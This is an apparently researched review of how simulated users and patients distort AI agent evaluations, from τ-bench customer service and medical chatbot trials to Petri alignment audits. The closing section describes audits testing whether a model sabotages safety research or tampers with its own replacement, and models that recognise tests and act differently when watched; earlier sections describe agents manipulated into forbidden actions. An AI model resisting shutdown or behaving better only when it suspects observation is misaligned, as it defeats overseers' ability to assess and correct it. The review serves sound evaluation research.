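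Tests of language models can repeat the mistake of pairing an agent with a copy of itself. In *DuoCook* (2026), a cooking benchmark with 20 maps, the same model controls both cooks, which share a notebook in the main condition. The scores for models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 measure how well a model plans for two players, and may overstate how well it would work with a stranger. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest that did pair language-model agents with unfamiliar partners, in text-based social situations. The paper linked many of the weaker results to agents losing track of their goals or being susceptible to selfish behaviour.

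Varied artificial partners can rule out policies that work only with their own copies, but choosing among the better policies still requires tests with people. Some recent studies with people also record more than the number of soups delivered. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counted collisions per delivery in games with 40 participants, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) asked 73 participants whether each agent frequently got in their way. Both measures are closer to safety than the joint score, since an agent can deliver many soups while repeatedly blocking its partner.

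*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly how well rankings with artificial partners predict results with people. It plans a study in which 100 people will play a game alone and with four types of agent. Comparing each person's scores with their own baseline should help to separate an agent's contribution from the player's skill, which a simple average over players does not do.

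## Simulated customers: the same service agent tested with 451 people

In customer service, as in the cooking game, a person can replace the simulated partner while everything else stays the same. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which a service agent for a shop or an airline talks to a simulated customer. The service agent is the policy under test. It is a language model that has the company's rules and tools for looking up and changing records in the company's database. The customer is a second language model with private instructions, for example to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version.

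The agent and the customer exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. There are 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

The test covers safety by requiring the agent to follow the company's rules. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the rules forbid. The agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The software blocks some forbidden actions, such as charging a card not in the customer's profile, but accepts others, so an agent that gives in to an insistent customer can alter the database and score 0.

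This check misses some violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent scores 1 even if it processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm, because the database still ends up correct. The shop tasks also depend little on the rules. When Yao and colleagues withheld the rules from GPT-4o, the best model they tested, its success rate fell from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks but from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks.

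The customer's persistence also matters, because a customer who accepts the first refusal never tests whether the agent would give in to the third demand. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench fixes the customer's willingness in advance, so the simulated customer has to pursue its goal and cannot lose interest the way a real one might.

### People in the customer's place

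In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.2, with 451 people and with 31 simulated customers. They recruited the people online in the United States, gave them the same tasks as the simulators and asked them to play the customer in a chat window. Each of three groups of people covered all 165 tasks, for 495 conversations in total. Each simulator also went through the tasks three times.

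The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated customers, up to 77.8% of the time. A developer who used the simulator that gave the highest success rate would therefore see a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4% and miss about two in five failures. Chance typically moves a success rate over 495 conversations by only about two points, so it cannot explain this gap, even though 77.8% is the highest of 31 results.

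The inflation grows if a company needs the agent to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a success rate of 77.8% would succeed in four attempts in a row 37% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 63.6% would do so 16% of the time.

The agent's success rate with human participants may be too high, because Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly or made too little effort. Real customers can also be careless or uncooperative. Carroll and colleagues similarly removed uncooperative games from their cooking study.

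### Four differences in behaviour

Zhou and colleagues compared the customers' style, how they shared information, how they dealt with uncertainty, and how they reacted when something went wrong. The table gives examples of each.

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Style: messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style: messages with polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
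| Information: identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Uncertainty: messages that express doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Uncertainty: messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction: messages that suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for identification, the human participant gives just a name and postcode, has to try again when the look-up fails, and does not know which order it was. The conversation takes eight turns. GPT-4o, in the same role, answers in full sentences and finishes in three turns.

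In an airline task, the agent opens the wrong booking. The human participant curtly tells the agent twice that it is the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologises and approves adding bags to a booking that the agent has just described as a different trip.

The figures on reactions are the least reliable, because Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

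Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". The success rates support this, but the study does not establish which differences in behaviour make the agent's work easier. A second measure, the *expected calibration error*, suggests that style matters less than one might think. It sorts the tasks into levels of difficulty and averages the gap between simulated and human results:

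error = Σ (share of tasks at level i) × |success with simulator at level i − success with people at level i|

Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy half of the tasks and 30% of the hard half with simulated customers, and on 80% and 40% with people. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 0.10.

When Zhou and colleagues compared their three groups of people with one another, the calibration error was 0.081, so even a perfect simulator could hardly do much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, although it scored only 60 out of 100 on their overall index of similarity to people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index score, 76, but a larger error of 0.119. GPT-4o had an error of 0.096 despite its politeness. A simulator can evidently sound unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rates.

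### When more human-like simulators score lower

Four of the 31 simulators were models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people, and the simulators' similarity to people was also low. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success to the simulators' difficulty following complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

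This explanation is plausible, and it gives a reason not to treat a low score as a sign of realism. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes research in which user models trained on real conversations lowered the measured performance of AI assistants, and interprets the drop as evidence of weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But a confused simulator would also lower the scores, so distinguishing the two causes requires results with people on the same tasks.

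Asking a general-purpose model to behave more like a person did not work well either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of frustration became rarer. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Zhou and colleagues tested a single prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt might succeed.

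### An earlier study with errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on shop tasks only. They first changed the simulated customer while keeping the agent the same. Across all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For the comparison with people, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. This set the simulated success rate at 50%. With participants from the United States, the rate was 45.2%, but the simulator underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated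 success rate was 60%.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks partly results from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing in all five runs. If it did, it would be put in the hardest group, and the agent would then appear to succeed more often with people than with the simulator even if the two behaved identically. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by averaging over all 31 simulators to decide how hard a task was.

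The overestimate on moderate tasks rests on three tasks, but selection does not readily explain it, and it agrees with the inflation that Zhou and colleagues found. Hard tasks were much more common among the 18 than in the full benchmark, so the underestimates had more weight in this study. The two results are therefore compatible. Simulated customers usually make the agent look better, and the apparent exception on hard tasks is uncertain.

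Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulator's error depends on who the customers are. Among white participants who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly as the simulator predicted. Among Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, so the simulator overstated success by nearly 11 points. The calibration error was 0.117 for the white participants and 0.203 for the Black participants. The difference in success between the two groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, it was 19 points, though only 22 of the Black participants were that old. Participants under 35 from India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

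A single average success rate would hide these differences. Simple prompt changes did not reliably correct them. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced its calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same method increased the error for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

### Whose failure is it?

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The agent alone was responsible for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulators. The customer alone was responsible for 62.2% and 40.0%, respectively, often through a misunderstanding or by carrying out only part of the instructions.

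If these shares apply to all the conversations, the agent alone caused a failure in roughly 13% of conversations with Americans and 24% of those with simulators. Simulated customers therefore made the agent look worse by this measure, even though its overall success rate was higher with them. The samples are small, but the reversal matters for safety because τ-bench records a failure when a participant forgets to ask for the second exchange, whereas when a real customer forgets, the agent may have made no error.

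Simulated customers can also break their instructions without affecting the score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulated customers on 375 tasks from a later version of τ-bench, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer. The customer had violated its instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations.

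The most common violation, with 480 cases, was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated telecom customer began by stating a name and phone number. Such leaks changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, in no consistent direction. But in successful conversations with leaks, the agent made about one fewer tool call. If a safe agent should verify a caller's identity before changing an account, a test in which the customer volunteers the details can't show whether the agent would have asked for them.

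The simulated customer abandoned its goal only 134 times, for example by stopping early or accepting a forbidden outcome, but doing so reduced the success rate by about 52 points. These failures count against the agent even though the customer caused them. In other conversations the customer pretended to act. One said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

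Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulators obey their instructions, not whether they resemble people. They used one language model to write the criteria and to apply them. In telecom tasks where the customer had to change a setting, a mechanical check found 54 conversations with a missing action, and 23 of these had passed every criterion. The measured violation rate may therefore be too low.

### Success is a poor substitute for safety

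Both comparisons with people used role-playing participants who had no money or travel plans at stake. Real customers might push harder for a refund or give up sooner. Later audits found faulty tasks and scoring rules in the version of τ-bench that Zhou and colleagues used. These faults affect tests with both people and simulators, but they make the absolute success rates less reliable.

In a survey after each conversation, participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and that it had failed or only partially succeeded in 33% of those that scored 1. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic score. From a safety perspective, some of the disagreement could instead come from a weakness of the participants' ratings, since a customer who receives a forbidden refund has good reason to call the conversation a success.

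A score of 0 can mean that the agent granted such a refund or that it failed to complete a legitimate exchange. A company therefore cannot use the 14-point inflation to work out how much testing with simulated customers understates the rate of harmful actions. Counting forbidden changes to the database separately would be more useful.

Neither study shows whether simulated customers would change the ranking of two agents, because each tested only one agent with people. Evidence from other tasks is somewhat encouraging. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier project, SimulatorArena, found a strong correlation between simulated and human rankings of AI assistants in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Those rankings concerned the quality of the help, which may have little to do with refusing a persistent customer.

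### Sandboxes that count harmful actions

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measures harm directly, using 132 scenarios with benign or malicious simulated users. In one, a user tries to convince a smart-home system that the smoke in the kitchen is not a fire. Across more than 8,000 simulated conversations, the tested models behaved riskily in 62% of cases. Malicious users often manipulated the models, while benign users sometimes helped them avoid mistakes by supplying missing information. Simulated users who volunteer too much information could therefore make the models look safer than they are here too.

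GPT-4o played the user, simulated the tools and judged the results in the main experiments. No real users took part. People read 100 of the conversations and found the simulated user believable in 92% of them. This is a weak check, because a single polite customer is believable, and the error appears only across many conversations, when half of all messages are polite. Zhou, Kim and colleagues caution against concluding that simulated users can replace real ones.

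*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with real software tools in an isolated environment, along with simulated colleagues and customers. In some of the 356 tasks, a customer persuades the agent to grant an unauthorised discount, or a dismissed employee asks it to make private code public. Seven models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the runs that reached a dangerous point. Between 35% and 49% of all runs broke down before that point, often because the agent could not navigate a website.

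The comparison between models depended heavily on the simulated users' intentions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour when the user's request was benign, at 85.7%, but one of the lowest when the user was openly malicious, at 30%, compared with 80.7% for o3-mini. A benchmark with mostly malicious users would therefore favour Claude Sonnet 3.7 over o3-mini, and one with mostly benign users would do the reverse. The tasks also differed between these conditions, so intentions may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a model's overall rate depends on the mix of users the designers chose.

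Vijayvargiya and colleagues had people check the automatic judge on 100 runs, but they did not compare the simulated customers with real ones. The reviewers classified 72% of the runs as unsafe, twice as many as the judge did, so the published rates of unsafe behaviour are probably too low. How the simulated customers affected those rates is unknown. They might be less inventive than a real fraudster, which would make the agent look safer than it is, or more patient and articulate than most people, which would make it look less safe.

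### Simulators grounded in real conversations

One proposed remedy is to base simulators on recorded conversations. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google project that collected more than 4,000 conversations between people and AI assistants for buying clothes. Without telling the participants, the researchers sent some to a helpful assistant and others to one designed to misunderstand requests and return poor search results.

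They then built three simulators. The first received only general instructions, the second was also given similar human conversations as examples, and the third was trained on the human conversations. To test the second and third on unfamiliar behaviour, they gave them only conversations with the helpful assistant and then paired them with the bad one. Both showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as people had, while the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient.

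The Google researchers recorded how people treated the bad assistant. Learned traffic lacks this kind of evidence, since nobody knows what real drivers would have done in ReactSim-Bench when the test car behaved unexpectedly. The researchers' simulators are still far from perfect, because a program trained to recognise simulated conversations identified nearly all of them.

Modelling particular individuals has had mixed results. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated each of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant, Rufus. The simulated shoppers' decisions on whether to buy closely matched those of the real shoppers (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Such a simulator might predict sales well but be useless for testing whether the assistant steers customers towards an unsafe product.

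*MIMESIS* (2026) trained the simulator with the best result on τ-bench, a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.135 for another specialised simulator and 0.188 for GPT-5.5. An error of 0.069 is about as small as the differences between Zhou and colleagues' groups of people. It means that the agent succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with people at each level of difficulty, but it doesn't show that the agent makes the same mistakes.

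*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also checked this, on a later version of τ-bench where agents succeeded with people 61% of the time. Its method, which gives the simulator a numerical profile of a user, generally reproduced the types of mistakes agents had made with real users well. But with one of the three underlying language models, the simulator without a profile came closest to the agents' success rate with people. The paper recommends checking outcomes directly instead of assuming that a more natural simulator will produce more accurate outcomes.

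That advice also applies to tests of realism. Hathidara and colleagues compare simulated and real users in 795 recorded conversations, without considering whether the task succeeds. The assistant's replies follow the recorded conversation, so an unusual message from the simulated user cannot change its course. This makes the comparison similar to an open-loop driving test. The ranking of similar simulators can also depend on which language model judges them.

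Zhou and colleagues propose a cheaper way to keep people in the process. Developers would compare agents on all tasks with simulated customers, then have people repeat a smaller set that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same. Zhou and colleagues have not tested this procedure, but its precision can be estimated roughly. With 100 human conversations per agent, chance typically moves a success rate by about 5 points. A sample of that size could reveal an inflation of 14 points, but is too small to rank two agents that differ by 3. If an agent grants a forbidden refund in one conversation out of 100, there is a 37% chance that the human sample will contain no cases.

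## Simulated patients and medical advice

People who ask a chatbot about an illness often don't know which of their symptoms matter, and a wrong answer can delay urgent treatment. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested chatbots as a source of medical advice in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (preprint 2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*). They ran the same cases with people and with simulated patients, much as Zhou and colleagues did with customers.

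Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and a team of physicians agreed on the correct answers. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a 20-year-old student develops a crippling headache on a night out. An important clue is that it hurts to look down, but the scenario also includes regular drinking and stressful exams as distractions. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and should go to an emergency department immediately.

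The 1,298 participants had to name the condition and choose a next step, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group chose their own source, typically a search engine, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and then had a language model play the patient in conversations with the same chatbots.

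| Who gives the final answer | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a chatbot | 60.7% | – |
| Person using a chatbot | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Person using other sources | 47.0% | no worse than with a chatbot |

Simulated patients overstated success in naming the condition by at least 26 percentage points. The failure rate was 39.3% with simulated patients and at least 65.5% with people, so a developer who relied on the simulation would miss about two in five failures. Of Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulated customers, the one that overstated success the most would lead a developer to miss about the same share.

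Whether a chatbot appears to help at all can also depend on whether the patients are simulated or real. With simulated patients, the chatbots scored nearly 14 points above the control group's 47.0%, but with people they scored at least 12 points below it. The first comparison is unfair because it compares a language model using a chatbot with people who had none. A fair comparison would need simulated patients without a chatbot. A developer with simulated results and a published human baseline could easily make this mistake.

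Bean and colleagues conclude that simulated conversations do not predict the failures they found with people. The error may differ between illnesses and between chatbots, so subtracting 26 points from every simulated score would not be a safe correction.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers studied about 30 conversations in detail, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. Participants often left out information that the chatbot needed. One participant, who was given a gallstones scenario, described severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, caused vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway meal, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer.

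In other conversations, the chatbot suggested the right condition but the participant did not choose it. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but at most 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. So participants adopted a correct suggestion from GPT-4o at most about 53% of the time (34.5/65.7). University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Slight changes in a question's wording also produced very different answers.

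A rough calculation shows how much each problem contributes. If people had supplied complete information, the chatbot might have suggested the right condition about 95% of the time. With people still adopting correct suggestions 53% of the time, they would have been right in about 50% of cases, barely more often than the control group. If they had instead described their symptoms as before but always recognised a correct suggestion, they would have been right in about 66%. (The 95% is an average over three models and the other figures are for GPT-4o, so these results are approximate.)

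A simulated patient can largely avoid both problems. Its instructions, which VentureBeat quotes, were to assess its symptoms from the written case with the chatbot's help, simplify the terminology, keep its messages short, and not use medical knowledge or invent symptoms. But these instructions do not remove what a language model learned in training. Its medical knowledge may lead it to mention that looking down hurts, which it associates with serious causes of headache, and to pick the right diagnosis from a list. The trial did not test this explanation separately. The simulated patients still did much worse than the models alone, so they also lost something when they shortened and reworded the case.

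Real patients have to decide what to mention without this knowledge. In *AI medical chatbots*, a column in *The BMJ*, Salisbury (2026) points out that patients rarely give all the relevant symptoms in their opening sentence and often add distracting details. Salisbury is also concerned that errors about the next step tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were. That makes the low success rate more worrying for safety than if most errors had sent healthy people to a doctor.

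### Adding forgetfulness to the simulation

One remedy is to make simulated patients worse at explaining themselves. *VeriSim* (2026) does this by adding problems such as forgetting and vagueness. With these patients, Meditron-70B, a medical language model, dropped from a score of 78.4 to 62.8, and the smaller BioMistral-7B dropped from 64.2 to 41.8. The gap between them grew from 14 to 21 points, so tests with cooperative patients had understated the smaller model's weakness. The order of the models did not change.

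These drops are in the expected direction, but their size depends on how much forgetfulness the designers add, and they can only set the right amount using data on real people. Human evaluators rated the realism of VeriSim's conversations at 4.05 out of 5, which shows that the simulated patients were believable but not that they forget as much as real patients do.

Other checks have the same limitation. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses real general-practice records to test medical agents. Two senior physicians reviewed 32 of its conversations and judged that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of the simulated patient's messages. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) instead compares simulated patients with human actors who play patients in medical training, because privacy rules often make real consultations hard to obtain. Comparison with actors is a more demanding standard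 than a plausibility rating, but the actors are not real patients either.

### Patients who have every symptom

Simulated patients can be believable individually but too similar to one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested this with 17 language models, which played people with psychiatric conditions and filled in standard questionnaires. On one of these, the PHQ-9, respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

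Two people can both score 18 on a questionnaire that rates nine symptoms from 0 to 3, yet have different sets of symptoms. One may have six symptoms nearly every day and lack the other three, while the second person lacks three different ones, so their answers differ by 3 points on each of six items. Simulated patients are more likely to score about 2 on every item, and so to resemble one another. Among responses with totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of items, compared with 10% to 15% for real respondents. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people.

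*The Average Patient* explains this with a limit on how varied the answers can be:

H(all answers) ≤ H(description) + Σ H(answer to item k | description)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and the description is the text that tells the model whom to play. If the description only names one of four severities, it contributes at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Any further variety must come from randomness in the answers, and the models usually gave much the same answer each time. In the extreme case where the severity determined every answer, a test with 10,000 simulated patients would contain only four different patients.

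This uniformity can make a medical agent look better or worse, depending on the measure. In simulated interviews, patients described only by severity appeared to have nearly every symptom, so an agent that reports symptoms the patient does not have would seldom be caught. But the agent in these interviews assigned only about a quarter of such patients to the severity they had been told to play, compared with about half of the patients given a real person's symptom profile. The instructions partly explain that low score. Models told to play a mildly depressed person had a median total of 12 on the PHQ-9, where the mild range is 5 to 9, so an agent that judged such a patient accurately would be marked wrong.

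Using real symptom profiles restored between half and two thirds of the missing variation in the interviews. Larger models, reasoning and different prompts helped less, so better language models alone may not solve the problem.

### Newer chatbots and real patients

The chatbots in the Oxford trial are old by late-2026 standards. But better medical knowledge alone could have done little to help them name conditions, since they already identified 94.9% when given the full scenario. They had more room to improve in choosing the next step, which they got right only 56.3% of the time. A newer chatbot could also do better by asking for missing information and presenting its conclusions more clearly.

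*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of having a chatbot question users about their symptoms. The researchers, most of them at Google, offered a chatbot built on Gemini to Fitbit app users, and 13,917 people with symptoms of their own completed at least one conversation. The study randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two covered the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, and two chose their own questions.

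The chatbot's answer counted as correct if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one that the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The versions that asked standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were correct 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions had 27.57% higher accuracy than the one that let the user lead the conversation.

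Breda and colleagues measured whether the chatbot suggested the right condition, not whether the participant believed it, so their result does not show that the gap in the Oxford trial has closed. The most comparable Oxford figure is GPT-4o's 65.7%, not the 34.5% for participants' final answers. The improvement over 65.7% is modest, and the two studies covered different illnesses. Only 1,228 of Breda and colleagues' participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some may have known it before they described their symptoms.

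The difference between the five versions is stronger evidence, because it comes from random assignment. It also shows how a simulated patient could distort a ranking. If the patient volunteers every important symptom in the first message, as an over-cooperative simulated customer might, a chatbot that asks good questions gains little over one that asks none. Developers might then remove the questions to save time, even though *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that people seeking answers about their own health value a chatbot's questions, even when these delay the answer by several turns.

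SymptomAI's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

Another Google chatbot, AMIE, took medical histories from 98 patients at a Boston clinic in the days before their appointments. The study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), later appeared in *The Lancet*. The chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

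These results are encouraging, but 98 conversations without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. The study had no comparison group. Its patients were also about to see a doctor, a protection that people who use a chatbot to decide whether to see one don't have.

Randomised trials with patients do not always measure accuracy either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes one in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist, but the main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. A Chinese trial with 6,360 lay participants, which finished in July 2025, is closer to the Oxford design. Participants answered a question about diagnosis and urgency on their own, then again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine, according to Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large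 Language Model Collaboration in China*. The results should show how much each tool adds to what each participant already knew.

### People acting out an illness

The Oxford participants were healthy volunteers. As The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out, they acted out written cases, so they too were simulated patients, though human ones. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone with gallstones can feel where the pain is and answer a question about it, while a participant has to find that detail in a text or remember it. A sick person also has more reason to keep asking. But participants receive a text in which the important symptoms are already picked out, and a person in severe pain may describe them less clearly than a healthy volunteer. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which analyses conversations of this kind, adds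 that emotional responses may be weaker when nothing is at stake.

The objection is serious for the 34.5% figure, which may be well above or below the rate among people who are actually ill. It matters less for the comparison with the control group, who acted out the same cases. It hardly affects the comparison with simulated patients, because people and language models received the same cases and still produced very different results. If language models cannot reproduce how healthy people act out a written case, there is little reason to expect them to reproduce how sick people describe their own illness.

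Some evidence also suggests that people imitate patients better than language models do. *The Average Patient* uses a study of post-traumatic symptoms in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured because they were told it would reduce their tuition fees. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total score (95% interval 0.75 to 1.03). Language models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. This only partly supports using human actors, because the groups were small and the students filled in a questionnaire rather than explaining symptoms to a chatbot.

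Breda and colleagues' results suggest that patients leave out information even when they aren't acting, since people with real symptoms also got better diagnoses when the chatbot questioned them. Breda and colleagues are releasing anonymised conversations to qualified researchers, which could help to settle how much acting matters. Researchers could write up the cases with a known diagnosis and have both volunteers and language models act them out. Comparing those conversations with the real ones would show what each kind of stand-in leaves out.

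## Simulated users in alignment audits: when the tested model notices

Developers also use simulated users to look for *misalignment*, which is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. In a Petri audit, one language model, the *auditor*, plays the user and invents the surroundings, such as files, emails and the output of software tools. The model under test responds, and a third model, the *judge*, scores the conversation.

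A poor simulation can distort such an audit because a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Driving simulations do not have this problem, since a car does not drive more carefully because the traffic looks artificial. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about it.

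### One audit, step by step

An audit starts from a *seed instruction*, which describes in plain language the situation and the behaviour to look for. In one of Menon's experiments, the seed instruction is to test whether a coding assistant will interfere with its own replacement.

The auditor first writes the assistant's system prompt and defines its tools. It then plays a developer who wants help with a long machine-learning project. The project does not exist, so whenever the assistant opens a file or runs a program, the auditor makes up the result. After six to eight such steps, the auditor includes an alert in one of the results saying that a newer model is about to replace the assistant and all progress will be lost. The auditor continues the conversation to see whether the assistant wraps up its work, tells the user, carries on regardless or tampers with the shutdown. If nothing happens,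 the auditor can return to an earlier point and try again, which creates a new *branch* of the conversation. Finally, the judge reads the transcript and scores it on measures such as deception, flattery and overall concern.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but Anthropic cautioned that the model's speculation about being in a test complicated the comparison. Petri has since been part of the alignment assessment of every new Claude model. Companies publish such results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model frequently voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which made the tests unreliable.

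### How suspicion biases the result

Let s be the share of audits in which the model suspects a test. Then

measured rate = (1 − s) × rate without suspicion + s × rate with suspicion

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it believes are real and suspects a test in 40% of audit conversations. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the audit measures a misbehaviour rate of 6%. If it instead treats suspected tests as a game and misbehaves in 30% of them, the audit measures 18%. The rate among real users who never arouse its suspicion would be 10% in both cases, so the same level of suspicion can make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

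A model can also suspect a test when its user is real. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two causes of evaluation awareness. *Environment-driven* awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible user or a tool that returns obviously fake output. *Task-driven* awareness comes from the situation itself, such as a request to work on the model's own replacement. If the same request would look equally suspicious in real use, the model may react the same way there, and the audit remains informative.

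Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. They gave the auditor realistic instructions and tools modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the auditor simulated ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the audits from real use only 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable, often because the stakes were so high. The researchers found no sabotage, but when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases.

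### Attempts to make audits more realistic

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back for revision. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions with more background detail and less obvious temptations. It tested both changes on ten models with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median relative reduction in voiced evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with the new instructions, and 47.3% with both.

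Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that these models often missed the temptation because it now appeared later and among mundane material. A model that misses the temptation looks safer whether or not it suspects a test.

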